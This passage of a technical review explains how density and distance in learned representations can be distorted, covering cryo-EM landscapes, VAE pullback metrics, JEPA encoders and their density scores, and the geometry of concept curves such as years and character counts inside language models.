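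Preparation can change the molecules. Dashti and colleagues note that freezing faithfully captures only processes that are slow compared with the freezing time, so molecules may cross low energy barriers as they cool. *CryoROLE* uses the angles between a ribosome's rigid parts as axes, and compares 655,257 images of ribosomes from an ordinary sample with 509,941 from a sample that underwent temperature annealing before freezing. An earlier study had found that annealing makes the shapes more uniform, so a difference between the two landscapes can reflect a real change in the populations. Contamination and missing parts can also affect a landscape. Lambrecht and colleagues decline to read one of theirs as energy because its main axes show which proteins are present in the complex.

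### Checks without the true populations

Different viewing directions can play the same role as the two cameras in the horse example. If a molecule's shape doesn't affect its orientation, images from every direction sample the same populations, so the share of images between two recognisable shapes should be the same in each direction. If only the densities differ, uneven stretch is the likely cause. If the shares differ too, the images may be in the wrong order or the directions may have sampled different populations. ManifoldEM includes a step to make the metrics of different directions consistent, but a shared scale can still be uneven in angle.

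Comparing the densities of two samples on the same axes cancels the stretch, because it affects both equally. Dashti and colleagues embedded the bound and unbound receptors together, so their data allow this comparison. The comparison fails if the added molecules themselves noticeably change the images, or if one sample is much noisier than the other.

Independent simulations can check the broad features of an energy landscape. Dashti and colleagues simulated the receptor at six points on their path and found that calcium binding became favourable from the third point onwards, which agrees qualitatively with the images. This agreement supports the order of the states but can't confirm the height of a barrier to within one $k_BT$.

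Researchers here also have a good physical model of how the instrument forms an image, which was not available for the horse's photographs. Given reconstructed structures along a path, they can simulate noiseless projections of neighbouring structures, measure the pixel distance between them and divide by the distance the atoms moved. This gives the local stretch directly, which they can use to calculate the density per unit of atomic movement. The correction is only as accurate as the structures, which are usually least certain at the top of a barrier, where there are few images to reconstruct them from.

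## Latent spaces of trained image models

A trained image model can give any image a position in its latent space, including images that were not in its training data. The meaning of distance and crowding in that space depends on what the model was trained to do, such as produce realistic images or recognise two crops of the same photograph. These goals differ from placing similar images close together and common images in crowded regions, which is how researchers often interpret the positions.

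### Relabelling a latent space

A generative image model such as a variational autoencoder (VAE) has three parts. The encoder turns an image into a short vector, and the decoder turns a vector back into an image. The prior is a probability distribution over vectors, usually a standard Gaussian. Decoding a vector drawn from the prior produces a new image, and training adjusts the model so that these images follow the distribution of the training images.

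Many different latent spaces fit the same images equally well. Let $f$ be the decoder and $A$ any smooth, invertible relabelling of the latent vectors. A second model can use $w = A(z)$ instead of $z$, decode with $f \circ A^{-1}$, and take as its prior the distribution of $A(z)$ when $z$ is drawn from the old prior. Both models generate the same distribution of images, so, as with the relabelled angles of the turntable, we can't use the images to choose between them.

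Requiring a Gaussian prior removes only part of this freedom. A standard Gaussian in two dimensions is the same in every direction, so rotating each vector about the origin by an angle that depends only on its length doesn't change the distribution. Suppose the rotation is zero up to length 1 and grows smoothly to a half turn at length 2. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, which were 1 apart, are now 3 apart.

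In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model twice on gene-activity data. Both latent spaces showed similar clusters of cells, but the distances between cell types differed considerably between the two runs.

### Measuring length through the decoder

Syrota and colleagues leave the coordinates arbitrary and look for distances that don't depend on them. Their solution is to measure a small latent step $dz$ by how much it changes the decoded image. If $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, the length of the step is

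$$\lVert J\,dz\rVert = \sqrt{dz^\top J^\top J\,dz}$$

The matrix $J^\top J$ is the pullback metric. Relabelling the latent coordinates doesn't change the lengths it gives. If $w = A(z)$ and $A'$ is the Jacobian of $A$, the step $dz$ becomes $A'\,dz$ and, by the chain rule, the new decoder's Jacobian is $J A'^{-1}$. The resulting change in the image is $J A'^{-1} A'\,dz = J\,dz$, the same as before.

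The geodesic distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest path between them, found by adding up small steps along it. Syrota and colleagues prove that this distance is identifiable, meaning that two models producing the same distribution of images must give the same geodesic distance between any two of those images. The same holds for angles, areas and volumes. The proof assumes a bounded latent space and a smooth decoder that maps different vectors to different images and whose output changes at a nonzero rate in every latent direction. It also assumes all candidate decoders can produce the same set of images. An ordinary VAE doesn't guarantee that different vectors give different images.

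Straight-line distances in the latent space are identifiable only if the decoded images form a flat manifold, one that could be unrolled like a sheet of paper. Photographs of an object from every direction generally form a closed surface like a sphere, which can't be flat everywhere. A model with identifiable straight-line distances must therefore misrepresent the geometry of such images. This problem doesn't arise with a single latent variable, because any curve can be straightened without changing lengths along it.

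Syrota and colleagues tested the theory by training 30 models from different random starts. They chose 100 pairs of test images and measured each pair's distance in every model. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their mean, so that they could fairly compare two distance measures with different units.

Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances on both datasets tested. The first was three classes of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a two-dimensional latent space and a decoder built to meet the theorem's conditions ($t = -8.64$). The second was CelebA, a collection of face photographs, with a 64-dimensional latent space and an ordinary decoder that might map different vectors to the same image ($t = -22.33$).

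The paper reports p-values of 1.00 for these results because its null hypothesis is that geodesic distances vary less. A high p-value can't confirm a null hypothesis, but if the hypotheses were swapped, as is usual, the same statistics would give p-values far below one in a million. The statistics show that the difference is reliable but don't measure its size. The CelebA result is encouraging because the method helped even without the theorem's guarantee.

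### Reproducible but still distorted

Reproducibility alone is a weak requirement. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 1 between any two different points, which would be the same in every model but almost useless. They therefore also require a distance to be meaningful, and argue that length along the manifold of decoded images meets this requirement.

For the turntable, this length is pixel length. Suppose 30 VAEs learn to perfectly reproduce photographs of the glowing ball taken from an elevation of 30 degrees. Their latent spaces may all look different, but in each one the geodesic length of a quarter turn centred on the front is 1.5 times that of a quarter turn centred on the side. If an analyst counts photographs per unit of this length, the false peaks at the sides appear at full height in all 30 models.

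Agreement between retrained models therefore doesn't show whether the camera introduced distortion. Models trained on the left camera's photographs of the horse would agree with one another, as would models trained on the right camera's, but the two groups would give different estimates of which positions were most common.

Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distance between images affects the result, and ask whether they have only replaced one difficult problem with another. They reply that most data come with units of measurement, which makes a suitable distance easier to choose, and that stating the choice makes an analysis more transparent. They add that they use the distance only for very small steps. Using small steps avoids the saturation of pixel distance over long ones, but any unevenness in the local stretch remains.

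The reply works well when the decoder's output is measured in units of the quantity of interest. If a decoder produces the positions of atoms in nanometres, a path's length describes how far the atoms move. But pixel values measure brightness, and an analyst who wants the angle of a turntable has no reason to think that equal changes in brightness mean equal turns.

If a matrix $M$ gives a better measure of small changes in the image, the pullback can use it, and the latent metric becomes $J^\top M J$. With Singer and Coifman's bursts, $M$ is the pseudoinverse of each burst's covariance. If the bursts are equal and there is no camera noise, the latent length of a small step is proportional to the turn. Retraining the model can't supply the information that the bursts add.

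Geodesic distances are also slower to compute, because each one requires a search for the shortest path. Syrota and colleagues consider the extra computation worthwhile for scientific work.

### Outliers under a perfect density model

Generative models are also used to flag unusual images, on the assumption that such images have low density, but this often fails. Several groups found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, failed to flag photographs of house numbers as outliers. Many researchers blamed inaccurate density estimates, but Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density depends on how the images are represented applies even to a perfect model.

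Changing how pixel brightness is stored can greatly change the relative density of two images. Suppose a perfect model gives the same density to two images of 1,000 pixels, a dark one with every pixel at a brightness of 0.01 and a bright one with every pixel at 0.81. Storing the square root of each value instead, 0.1 and 0.9, is similar to how ordinary image files encode brightness. It keeps the same information but spreads dark values out and squeezes bright ones together. The bright image's relative density grows by a factor of 9 for every pixel, so its density is now $9^{1000}$ times that of the dark one.

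Le Lan and Dinh also built an example with 15,625 coloured pixels. Nearly all are almost black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a slightly lighter near-black. A person would pick out the white pixels, but their range of colours is a thousand times smaller than that of the almost-black pixels, so the two groups have the same density. A perfect density model flags only the slightly lighter pixels, which a person would hardly notice.

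The typicality test flags images whose log density is far above or below the average. It fails on the same example. It also fails when a relabelling spreads the data evenly, because every image then has the average density.

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data, an outlier detector should give the same answer under any continuous, invertible relabelling of the data. No method based on density alone can meet this standard. The default representation of an image reflects past choices, such as manufacturers' use of a reference portrait known as the "Shirley card" to tune film and camera sensors. This weakens the objection that the standard is too strict because analysts usually have a sensible representation and no reason to scramble it.

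A recent approach takes density scores from encoders that have no decoder and are trained to give the latent space a density chosen in advance.

### Encoders with a prescribed density

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of views, such as two crops of the same photograph. Its encoder learns to make one view's vector predictable from the other's, often by making the two nearly equal. An encoder could do this perfectly by giving every image the same vector, so the training loss needs a second term to prevent this collapse.

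*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) prevents it by pushing the vectors towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which has the same spread in every direction. Its method, SIGReg, projects a batch of vectors onto many random directions and penalises any projection that isn't Gaussian. If the projections onto all directions are Gaussian, so is the whole distribution.

They chose a Gaussian because they want an encoder that works well for tasks nobody has specified yet, not because of how often different images occur. They prove that if the vectors spread more in some directions than in others, a simple predictor that uses them does worse on some possible tasks. They also prove that the Gaussian minimises a measure of error for nearest-neighbour prediction.

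Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026), in *SPHERE-JEPA*, spread the vectors evenly over a sphere instead of using a Gaussian target. They argue that the Gaussian's uneven density biases nearest-neighbour predictions, because a point's neighbours tend to lie on its more crowded side. The change improved classification on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of labelled photographs, by 1.8 percentage points, and a score for finding similar textures by more than six points. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, in *Rectified LpJEPA*, use a target that favours sparse vectors.

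A circle is the simplest case of an even target. Suppose that an encoder places photographs of a turntable evenly around a circle and keeps them in order. If $F(\theta)$ is the share of photographs between a starting angle and $\theta$, the only possible position for a photograph, apart from the choice of starting point and direction, is

$$\varphi(\theta) = 2\pi F(\theta)$$

The even spacing, as on a t-SNE or UMAP plot, removes the horse's false peaks but also any real peak caused by a table that pauses.

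### Where the density goes

The information about density is still in the encoder, but it has moved into the encoder's local stretch. To spread the photographs evenly, the encoder has to stretch crowded parts of the data and compress sparse ones. For the circle, a small step $du$ in pixel length moves the vector by

$$\frac{d\varphi}{du} = \frac{2\pi\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{s(\theta)\,d\theta} = 2\pi q(\theta)$$

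where $q = p/s$ is the density per unit of pixel length. The encoder's Jacobian therefore contains the density that its output no longer shows.

Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, turn this into a score for any image $x$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ of the encoder's Jacobian are its stretch factors in perpendicular directions, and JEPA-SCORE is the sum of their logarithms:

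$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \log \sigma_k(x)$$

A high score means the encoder strongly stretches the space around that image, which suggests a high density of training images there. The derivation assumes perfect training and treats a Gaussian in many dimensions as evenly spread over a sphere, since nearly all its points are about equally far from the centre. It also can't separate the densities of images that the encoder maps to the same vector.

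Balestriero and colleagues first tested the score on artificial data with a known density. Across 16 combinations of dimension and sample size, its correlation with the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. More data often raised the correlation, but not always. The score accounted for about 41% to 88% of the variation in log density. This is good evidence that the Jacobian contains the density, but the score can still be wrong about individual points.

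They then applied the score to existing encoders, including DINOv2, MetaCLIP and I-JEPA. Within an ImageNet class, the encoders gave their highest and lowest scores to the same kinds of images, and often to the same images. Photographs of galaxies, which were not in the training data, scored much lower than ImageNet photographs. But no one knows the true density of natural photographs, so these results can't show that the score is accurate.

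The score also measures density per unit of pixel distance. For the horse seen from the side, the score would be highest at the side-on poses even though the table turned steadily, so the false peaks would return. Something similar may affect the bird photographs in ImageNet, where flying birds scored high and seated birds low. A bird against a plain sky has few edges, so its picture changes little as it moves, and such pictures are close together in pixel distance. Flying birds may also be more common in the training images.

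*Beyond Generative Priors* (Park and Um, 2026) uses low JEPA-SCOREs to steer an image generator towards rare images. Park and Um compared two ways of finding the 25 rarest images in CIFAR-10. The images with the largest average distance to their nearest neighbours came from many classes. Those with the lowest JEPA-SCOREs, computed with DINOv2, were mostly birds (60%) and planes (24%), many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. Park and Um interpret these as images that are rare in the real world and not just in one dataset. This is plausible, since DINOv2 learned from 142 million varied images, but confirming it would require counting how often such subjects appear in those images.

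*LeCellModel* (2026) applies the idea to gene activity in single cells. It uses the Gaussian latent space to represent each cell's state but computes density separately, from the encoder's Jacobian. This is sensible because you can't tell from the positions alone which cell states are common. But this density is still measured in the chosen gene measurements, so preparing the data differently could change the ranking.

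### When training misses the target

Real encoders only approximate their target distribution. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg often fails to detect large departures from a Gaussian. They took batches of 256 vectors with 64 coordinates, confined them to fewer dimensions and adjusted them to reduce SIGReg's penalty. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32.

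Small batches can hide real differences in spread between directions, because even in a true Gaussian sample of 256 points, the spread varies by chance from one direction to another. Larger batches made the test more sensitive, but checking more directions did not. In trained LeJEPA encoders too, the vectors effectively used far fewer dimensions than were available.

The two parts of LeJEPA's training also conflict. In a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but the term that pulls views together favours short vectors for images whose views disagree. If the views of an image have vectors of length $\rho$ and their directions disagree by an amount $D$, the penalty is proportional to $\rho^2 D$. Suppose one image has $D = 1$, another has $D = 4$, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. The total penalty is proportional to $1 + 16 = 17$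 if the second image gets the longer vectors, and to $4 + 4 = 8$ if the first image does.

The images whose views disagree are usually ambiguous, for example because the object is small or partly hidden. Das and Chaudhari found that these images did have shorter vectors. To make use of this, they designed PolarReg, a replacement for SIGReg that controls the lengths and directions without requiring them to be independent. With PolarReg, a simple classifier was right on 76.7% of all ImageNet test images and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest vectors.

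Length also helped to detect unfamiliar images. It separated galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans from ImageNet photographs with scores between 0.80 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It missed mild blur and changes in contrast because training had made the encoder insensitive to them.

An analyst who took high density as a sign of familiarity would reach the opposite conclusion and rank a galaxy with a short vector as far more ordinary than a clear photograph of a ferret. In a standard Gaussian with 256 dimensions, nearly all vectors have a length close to 16, and fewer than one in 300 is shorter than 14. But density is highest at the centre, so at length 14 it is $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, times as high as at length 16. Vectors of length 14 are rare only because there is far less space at that distance from the centre.

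### Targets with the wrong shape

The crowding in a latent space is correct if the target matches the distribution of the underlying variables and the encoder recovers those variables. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that LeJEPA can recover them, up to a linear transformation, under certain conditions. In their theory, each pair of views shows the underlying state before and after a small random step. Like bursts, these pairs provide information that single images lack. The length-dependent rotation described earlier leaves a Gaussian unchanged, but it moves the two views in some pairs further apart, so training discourages it.

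The guarantee applies to Gaussian underlying variables. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to variables with other shapes, such as directions and joint angles. They find that variables distributed uniformly on a sphere can also be recovered if the training target is that same distribution. As in diffusion maps, training favours coordinates that change slowly from one state to the next.

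They tested this with images from three simulated systems: a robot that moves in a plane, with Gaussian positions; an object seen from directions spread evenly over a sphere; and an arm with two joints, whose pair of angles forms a torus. For each system, they trained encoders with each of the three distributions as the target. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true state that a linear formula could recover from the latent vectors.

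| System | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a plane (Gaussian) | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Viewing direction (sphere) | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two-joint arm (torus) | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The matching target gave the best result for every system. Encoders with matching targets also preserved paths through the true states, while the others distorted them. Some distortion was inevitable because any continuous map from a sphere to a plane gives at least one pair of opposite points the same position. An encoder with the two-dimensional Gaussian target therefore can't keep all viewing directions apart without tearing the sphere.

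Training with the matching torus target succeeded in only five of ten runs. The 0.996 in the table is the average of those five, and the other five averaged 0.597. The failures could be recognised without knowing the true angles, because their training losses stayed above the expected values.

Several of the scores are low mainly because the latent space has too few dimensions, not because the density is wrong. The test describes a viewing direction by three coordinates and the arm by four, a sine and a cosine for each joint. A two-dimensional latent space can linearly recover at most two of these coordinates, which limits the score to 0.667 for the viewing direction and 0.5 for the arm. The measured scores were 0.669 and 0.493, equal to those limits within their margins of error. The sphere target has three coordinates, which raises the limit for the arm to 0.75, and the score was 0.737.

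A second experiment in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* separates the effect of the target's shape from the effect of having too few coordinates. The underlying state had up to 128 dimensions and lay on a product of two spheres, which needs 130 coordinates. The matching target recovered 0.967 of the variation, while a Gaussian target recovered 0.747 with 128 coordinates and 0.795 with all 130. The 130-coordinate Gaussian had enough coordinates and still recovered less, which is much better evidence that the target's shape matters.

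A well-spread latent space can also lose information that a task needs. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested whether 26 image encoders could match pictures by which shape was in which position when the colours changed. Accuracy had almost no correlation with how evenly the vectors used the available dimensions ($r = 0.10$), but it did correlate with how evenly the encoder responded to different small changes in the image, as measured by its Jacobian ($r = 0.69$).

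The three most accurate encoders were also the only ones that used an older design, ResNet-50, so design differences may explain part of this correlation. But Chung and Kim again found a correlation of 0.69 when they compared 13 versions of one model, CLIP, on natural photographs. Their metric measures how evenly the stretch is spread across directions, while JEPA-SCORE measures the total stretch, so a high value of one doesn't imply a high value of the other.

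### What crowding means in these spaces

If training achieves its target distribution, that distribution determines how densely the training images are packed in the latent space, regardless of how common each kind of image is. If the target is uniform, the images are spread evenly, so common kinds take up more space, as large groups do on a UMAP plot. If the target is Gaussian, density is highest at the centre, whatever the images show.

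Crowding becomes informative when the encoder is applied to new data. Let $p_{\text{train}}$ be the density of the training images and $p_{\text{new}}$ that of a new collection. With an even target, the encoder's stretch is proportional to $p_{\text{train}}$, so the new images have a latent density of

$$q_{\text{new}} \propto \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{train}}}$$

The camera's stretch cancels in this ratio, as it did in the comparison of Monday's and Tuesday's photographs. A crowded region contains images that are more common in the new collection than in training.

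With a Gaussian target, the analyst would also have to divide by the Gaussian density. With either target, the comparison works only if the encoder gives the relevant states different vectors, and whether it does depends on the views used in training. Many encoders learn to ignore changes such as cropping or colour. If the training pairs included rotated copies of each photograph, the horse seen from above would get the same vector at every angle, and a pause in its motion could not be detected from the vectors.

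## Distances between concepts inside language models

A language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long vector, and researchers can measure distances between these vectors as they do between photographs. The vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 trace a curve, and those for the months trace a loop. As with the horse, the right order along the curve doesn't guarantee the right spacing, even though text involves no camera or pixel distance to crowd the data together.

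The curves probably come from regularities in the text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that simple word embeddings, which learn only from such counts, therefore arrange months in a loop and years along an open curve. Large language models show the same shapes. When the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from Wikipedia's statistics, the months (excluding the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order, because seasonal words such as "ski" carry the same information.

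A token's vector encodes much besides the year. To isolate the year, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If they keep only the directions linked to years, the resulting vector mostly reflects the year.

### A concept as a metric space

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, by Alexander Modell, Patrick Rubin-Delanchy and Nick Whiteley, defines a concept as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. The simplest distance between two years is the number of years separating them. For calendar dates, it is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around a 365-day circle.

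Their first hypothesis, continuous correspondence, is that a continuous one-to-one map $\phi$ takes each value $z$ to a direction in the network's vector space. This is the usual condition for preserving topology, but it allows the map to stretch distances unevenly.

The second hypothesis concerns cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For values closer than some fixed distance, it requires

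$$\cos\big(\phi(z), \phi(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the values and $g$ is a smooth function that decreases at zero. Nothing else about $g$ needs to be known.

Matching path lengths follow in a few lines. Rescale every vector to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors is then 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and since $g(0) = 1$, for nearby values

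$$\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z')\rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

A small step $d$ in the concept therefore has length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ among the vectors. The factor is the same everywhere, so adding up small steps gives an isometry, up to a choice of unit. The hypothesis is strong because it requires a one-year step to change the similarity by the same amount in 1905 as in 1995. Whiteley and colleagues relied on a similar condition for their photographs of a car.

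Modell and colleagues propose two tests of a proposed metric for a concept. The direct test plots cosine similarity against squared distance in that metric and checks that similarity decreases as squared distance increases from zero. The indirect test estimates path lengths from chains of neighbours, as Isomap does, and compares them with distances in the proposed metric. If the metric is right, plotting the path lengths against these distances gives a straight line.

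### Years, dates and colours

In GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the vectors for the years were in almost perfect order. Modell and colleagues ranked them by path length from 1900 and compared this ranking with the calendar. Spearman's rank correlation was above 0.99, and Kendall's was 0.97, which means about 1.5% of pairs were in the wrong order.

But the path lengths had no regular linear relation to the number of years. Modell and colleagues then replaced calendar time with a logarithmic scale:

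$$u = \log(2019 - \text{year})$$

On this scale, the path lengths fitted a straight line, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99. The direct test also supported it, with a Chatterjee's coefficient of 0.84, where 1 means that one quantity exactly determines the other. Rank correlations are the same on either scale, so they could not show which scale was better.

The scale also determines how much of the curve each year takes up. A one-year step changes $u$ by about $1/(2019 - \text{year})$, which is 1/119 at 1900 and 1/20 at 1999. A year near 1999 is therefore about six times as long on the curve as one near 1900, and the years after 1970 fill half of the curve. If a collection of documents mentioned every year equally often, its points would look about six times sparser near 1999 than near 1900.

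Dates came closer to the obvious metric, which is circular distance in days. An OpenAI text-embedding model turned strings such as "1st January" into vectors, and path lengths between the vectors correlated at 0.97 with that distance. Cosine similarity stopped following the metric for dates far apart, much as pixel distance saturates, but the hypothesis only requires agreement over short distances. Colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, though Modell and colleagues found isometry only weakly plausible for them.

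They also re-examined vectors for days and months from Mistral 7B, a larger model. Earlier flat plots had shown circles, but plotting a third dimension showed that the loops also weave up and down. Karkada and colleagues explain why this doesn't appear in flat plots. In their theory, the coordinates of a loop are waves, and the slowest waves are the largest. The first two coordinates trace a circle once, and faster, smaller waves add ripples in other dimensions.

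Adding one more coordinate can make the spacing look worse than it is. In the theory the waves come in pairs, a sine and a cosine, and together they give a perfectly even loop. A three-dimensional plot keeps only one member of the second pair:

$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ r\cos 2\theta)$$

The local stretch of this curve is $\sqrt{1 + 4r^2\sin^2 2\theta}$, which rises and falls four times per turn. For the exponential co-occurrence pattern that Karkada and colleagues found for months, $r$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so the densest parts would be 1.4 to 2.2 times as dense as the sparsest. Some of the distortion in three-dimensional plots may therefore come from leaving out the fourth coordinate.

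### How far to trust the log scale

Modell and colleagues chose the log scale after calendar time had failed to fit, and they tested it on the same vectors. As with the turntable's angles, any ordered curve would fit if they could relabel the years however they liked. They used little of this freedom: they took a standard function and set its one constant to the year the model was released. That makes the fit more convincing, but the scale still needs a test on new data.

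A correlation of 0.99 also leaves the size of the stretch uncertain. Replacing 2019 with 2030 in the log scale gives distances that correlate above 0.99 with the original log distances, but the ratio of local stretch between the two ends of the century falls from 6 to 4.2. The sixfold figure is therefore a rough estimate. If the original log scale were exactly right, path lengths would still have a correlation of about 0.93 with calendar distances despite the sixfold variation in stretch, so the correlation of 0.97 for dates could occur even with considerable unevenness.

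The best independent support comes from Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*. They asked 12 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion parameters, to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. In most models, a log scale centred on a reference year best predicted the ratings. Groups of neurons showed a similar pattern. In the largest Qwen model, the logarithm of the distance from the reference year accounted for 76% of the variation in one layer's response to past years.

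Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 instead of fitting it. A separate estimate, based on where the models rated neighbouring years as least similar, placed it between 2010 and 2024 for the five models with a fairly clear result. This supports a scale that expands near the present, but not any particular constant. Similarity ratings also measure something different from path lengths between internal vectors.

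The theory of Karkada and colleagues doesn't explain the expansion. If co-occurrence depended only on the interval between two years, equal intervals would have equal lengths, and dropping the faster waves would distort both ends of the century alike, so something must make recent years different. Li and colleagues found that years in the distant past and future were crowded together in three separate text-embedding models, which suggests that the text contributes.

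The need for a low-dimensional projection is a more general weakness. For dates and colours, path lengths fitted a simple metric only after Modell and colleagues reduced 3,072 dimensions to a few principal components. They doubt that the discarded components were just noise, because these often showed clear structure. They suggest that a single circle of dates or hues doesn't fully capture similarity in meaning.

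The projection may also help for the same reason that blurring helped with sharp-edged images. Suppose that the similarity of two full vectors falls exponentially with the time $\Delta$ between them, as co-occurrence roughly does. The squared distance is then

$$2\left(1 - e^{-\Delta/\sigma}\right) \approx \frac{2\Delta}{\sigma}$$

for short intervals, where $\sigma$ sets how fast the similarity falls. Distance grows with the square root of time, so the local stretch doesn't exist and the second hypothesis fails. Keeping only the slowest waves makes the stretch finite again.

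The years needed no such projection because the sparse autoencoder had already selected a few directions, but this selection could also affect the lengths. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that autoencoders tend to split a curve among many overlapping directions, each covering part of it. If an analyst missed some of the directions that cover the early years, that part of the curve could come out too short.

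Nearest-neighbour paths can also take shortcuts. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarises evidence that several language models represent whole numbers on a kind of helix, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On such a curve, 17 can be closer to 27 than to 20, so a path that jumps between turns misses most of the curve's length. Modell and colleagues warn that shortcuts can cause enormous errors and analysts often have to remove bad links by hand.

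Modell's later method, in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, avoids the problem by fitting a smooth curve to vectors whose dates are known. Using 29,503 songs, films and books, it recovered a curve for release dates from 1950 to 2020 in Llama 2-7b. The paper defines a concept as a topological space, without a distance, so its claim about what the curve preserves is weaker.

### Counting characters and lengths of time

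*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found a similar curve in a much more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. They averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions held 95% of the variation among these averages, which followed a twisting curve through those dimensions as the count increased.

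The vectors for the counts lie on a curve, but a researcher could mistake it for a line because a linear formula predicts the count from the vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.985. According to Gurnee and colleagues, a curve works better because 150 counts on a line would need either a very long range or gaps so small that noise would blur neighbouring counts. A curve that bends through several dimensions can be longer without making any vector much longer than the others.

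The scale again seems uneven. Ten dictionary directions covered the curve. Each responded to a range of counts, and the ranges widened as the count rose. This suggests that one more character makes less difference at 120 than at 20. The study compares the widening with how animals represent numbers, but it doesn't give a formula for length along the curve.

Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied how seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters represent lengths of time. Their prompts described the same situations with ten time horizons, from one day to 500 years. They trained a classifier to separate short horizons from long ones and measured each horizon's position along the classifier's direction. Position rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the duration, with an average $R^2$ across layers of 0.905 to 0.954, depending on the model. On a logarithmic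 scale, the distance from one day to two days is the same as the distance from one year to two years.

Ten points spread over five orders of magnitude are a limited test of a formula, and position along one chosen direction differs from length along a curve. But the result shows that a log scale isn't unique to calendar years or to one small model.

Only some ordered quantities form clean curves inside language models. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for such curves in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found one-dimensional curves where the current token was enough to work out the value. Tasks that required combining information from several positions, or extracting meaning, gave higher-dimensional or incoherent arrangements, which may have no single path along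 which to measure distance.

### The case for the model's own metric

Calendar time has so far been the standard for judging distortion in the model's curve, but one could reasonably use the model's internal distances as the standard instead. In the horse example, pixel distance was a nuisance because the researcher wanted to know about the turntable. A researcher who studies a language model wants to know about the model, and its internal distances help to show which differences it can use. If noise is about equal along the curve, later layers can distinguish neighbouring years more reliably where the step per year is longer. The log scale would then be a finding about GPT-2, and correcting it to calendar time would remove that information.

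Claude's line-breaking shows that a network can use this geometry directly. An attention head, a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw on, compares vectors through their inner products. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve of character counts against a similar curve of line widths, so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width. The inner product is therefore largest when the line is nearly full.

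But the same result makes it harder to say that the model has a single metric. Each head transforms the vectors before comparing them, and a randomly chosen head in the same layer did not align the two curves this way. Two counts may therefore be far apart for one head and close together for another, and the distance between the untransformed vectors may differ from both.

The model's outputs offer a less arbitrary standard. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compared the curve of internal vectors in Llama 3.1 8B with the curve of its output probabilities on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" It then changed the internal vectors, either along their curve or in a straight line from start to finish, and measured the effect on the outputs. The last two columns of the table show how much the resulting outputs differ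 from those the model gives naturally, so lower is better.

| Concept | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Moving along the curve shifted probability smoothly from each day to the next, while moving in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. In the reverse test, the researchers searched for internal changes that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, and the paths they found bent towards the internal curve. This is the best evidence that the curve affects what the model does.

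The study is weaker evidence about the exact spacing, because it measures output distances with the Hellinger distance, which can't exceed 1. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and each neighbour 5%, the outputs for two adjacent answers are already 0.76 apart, and at 98% and 1% they are 0.90 apart. When the model is confident, the length of an output path therefore depends mostly on how many answers it passes through. The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages may mean only that each answer takes up about the same length inside the network. Ages would then be almost evenly spaced in this task, unlike the years in GPT-2.

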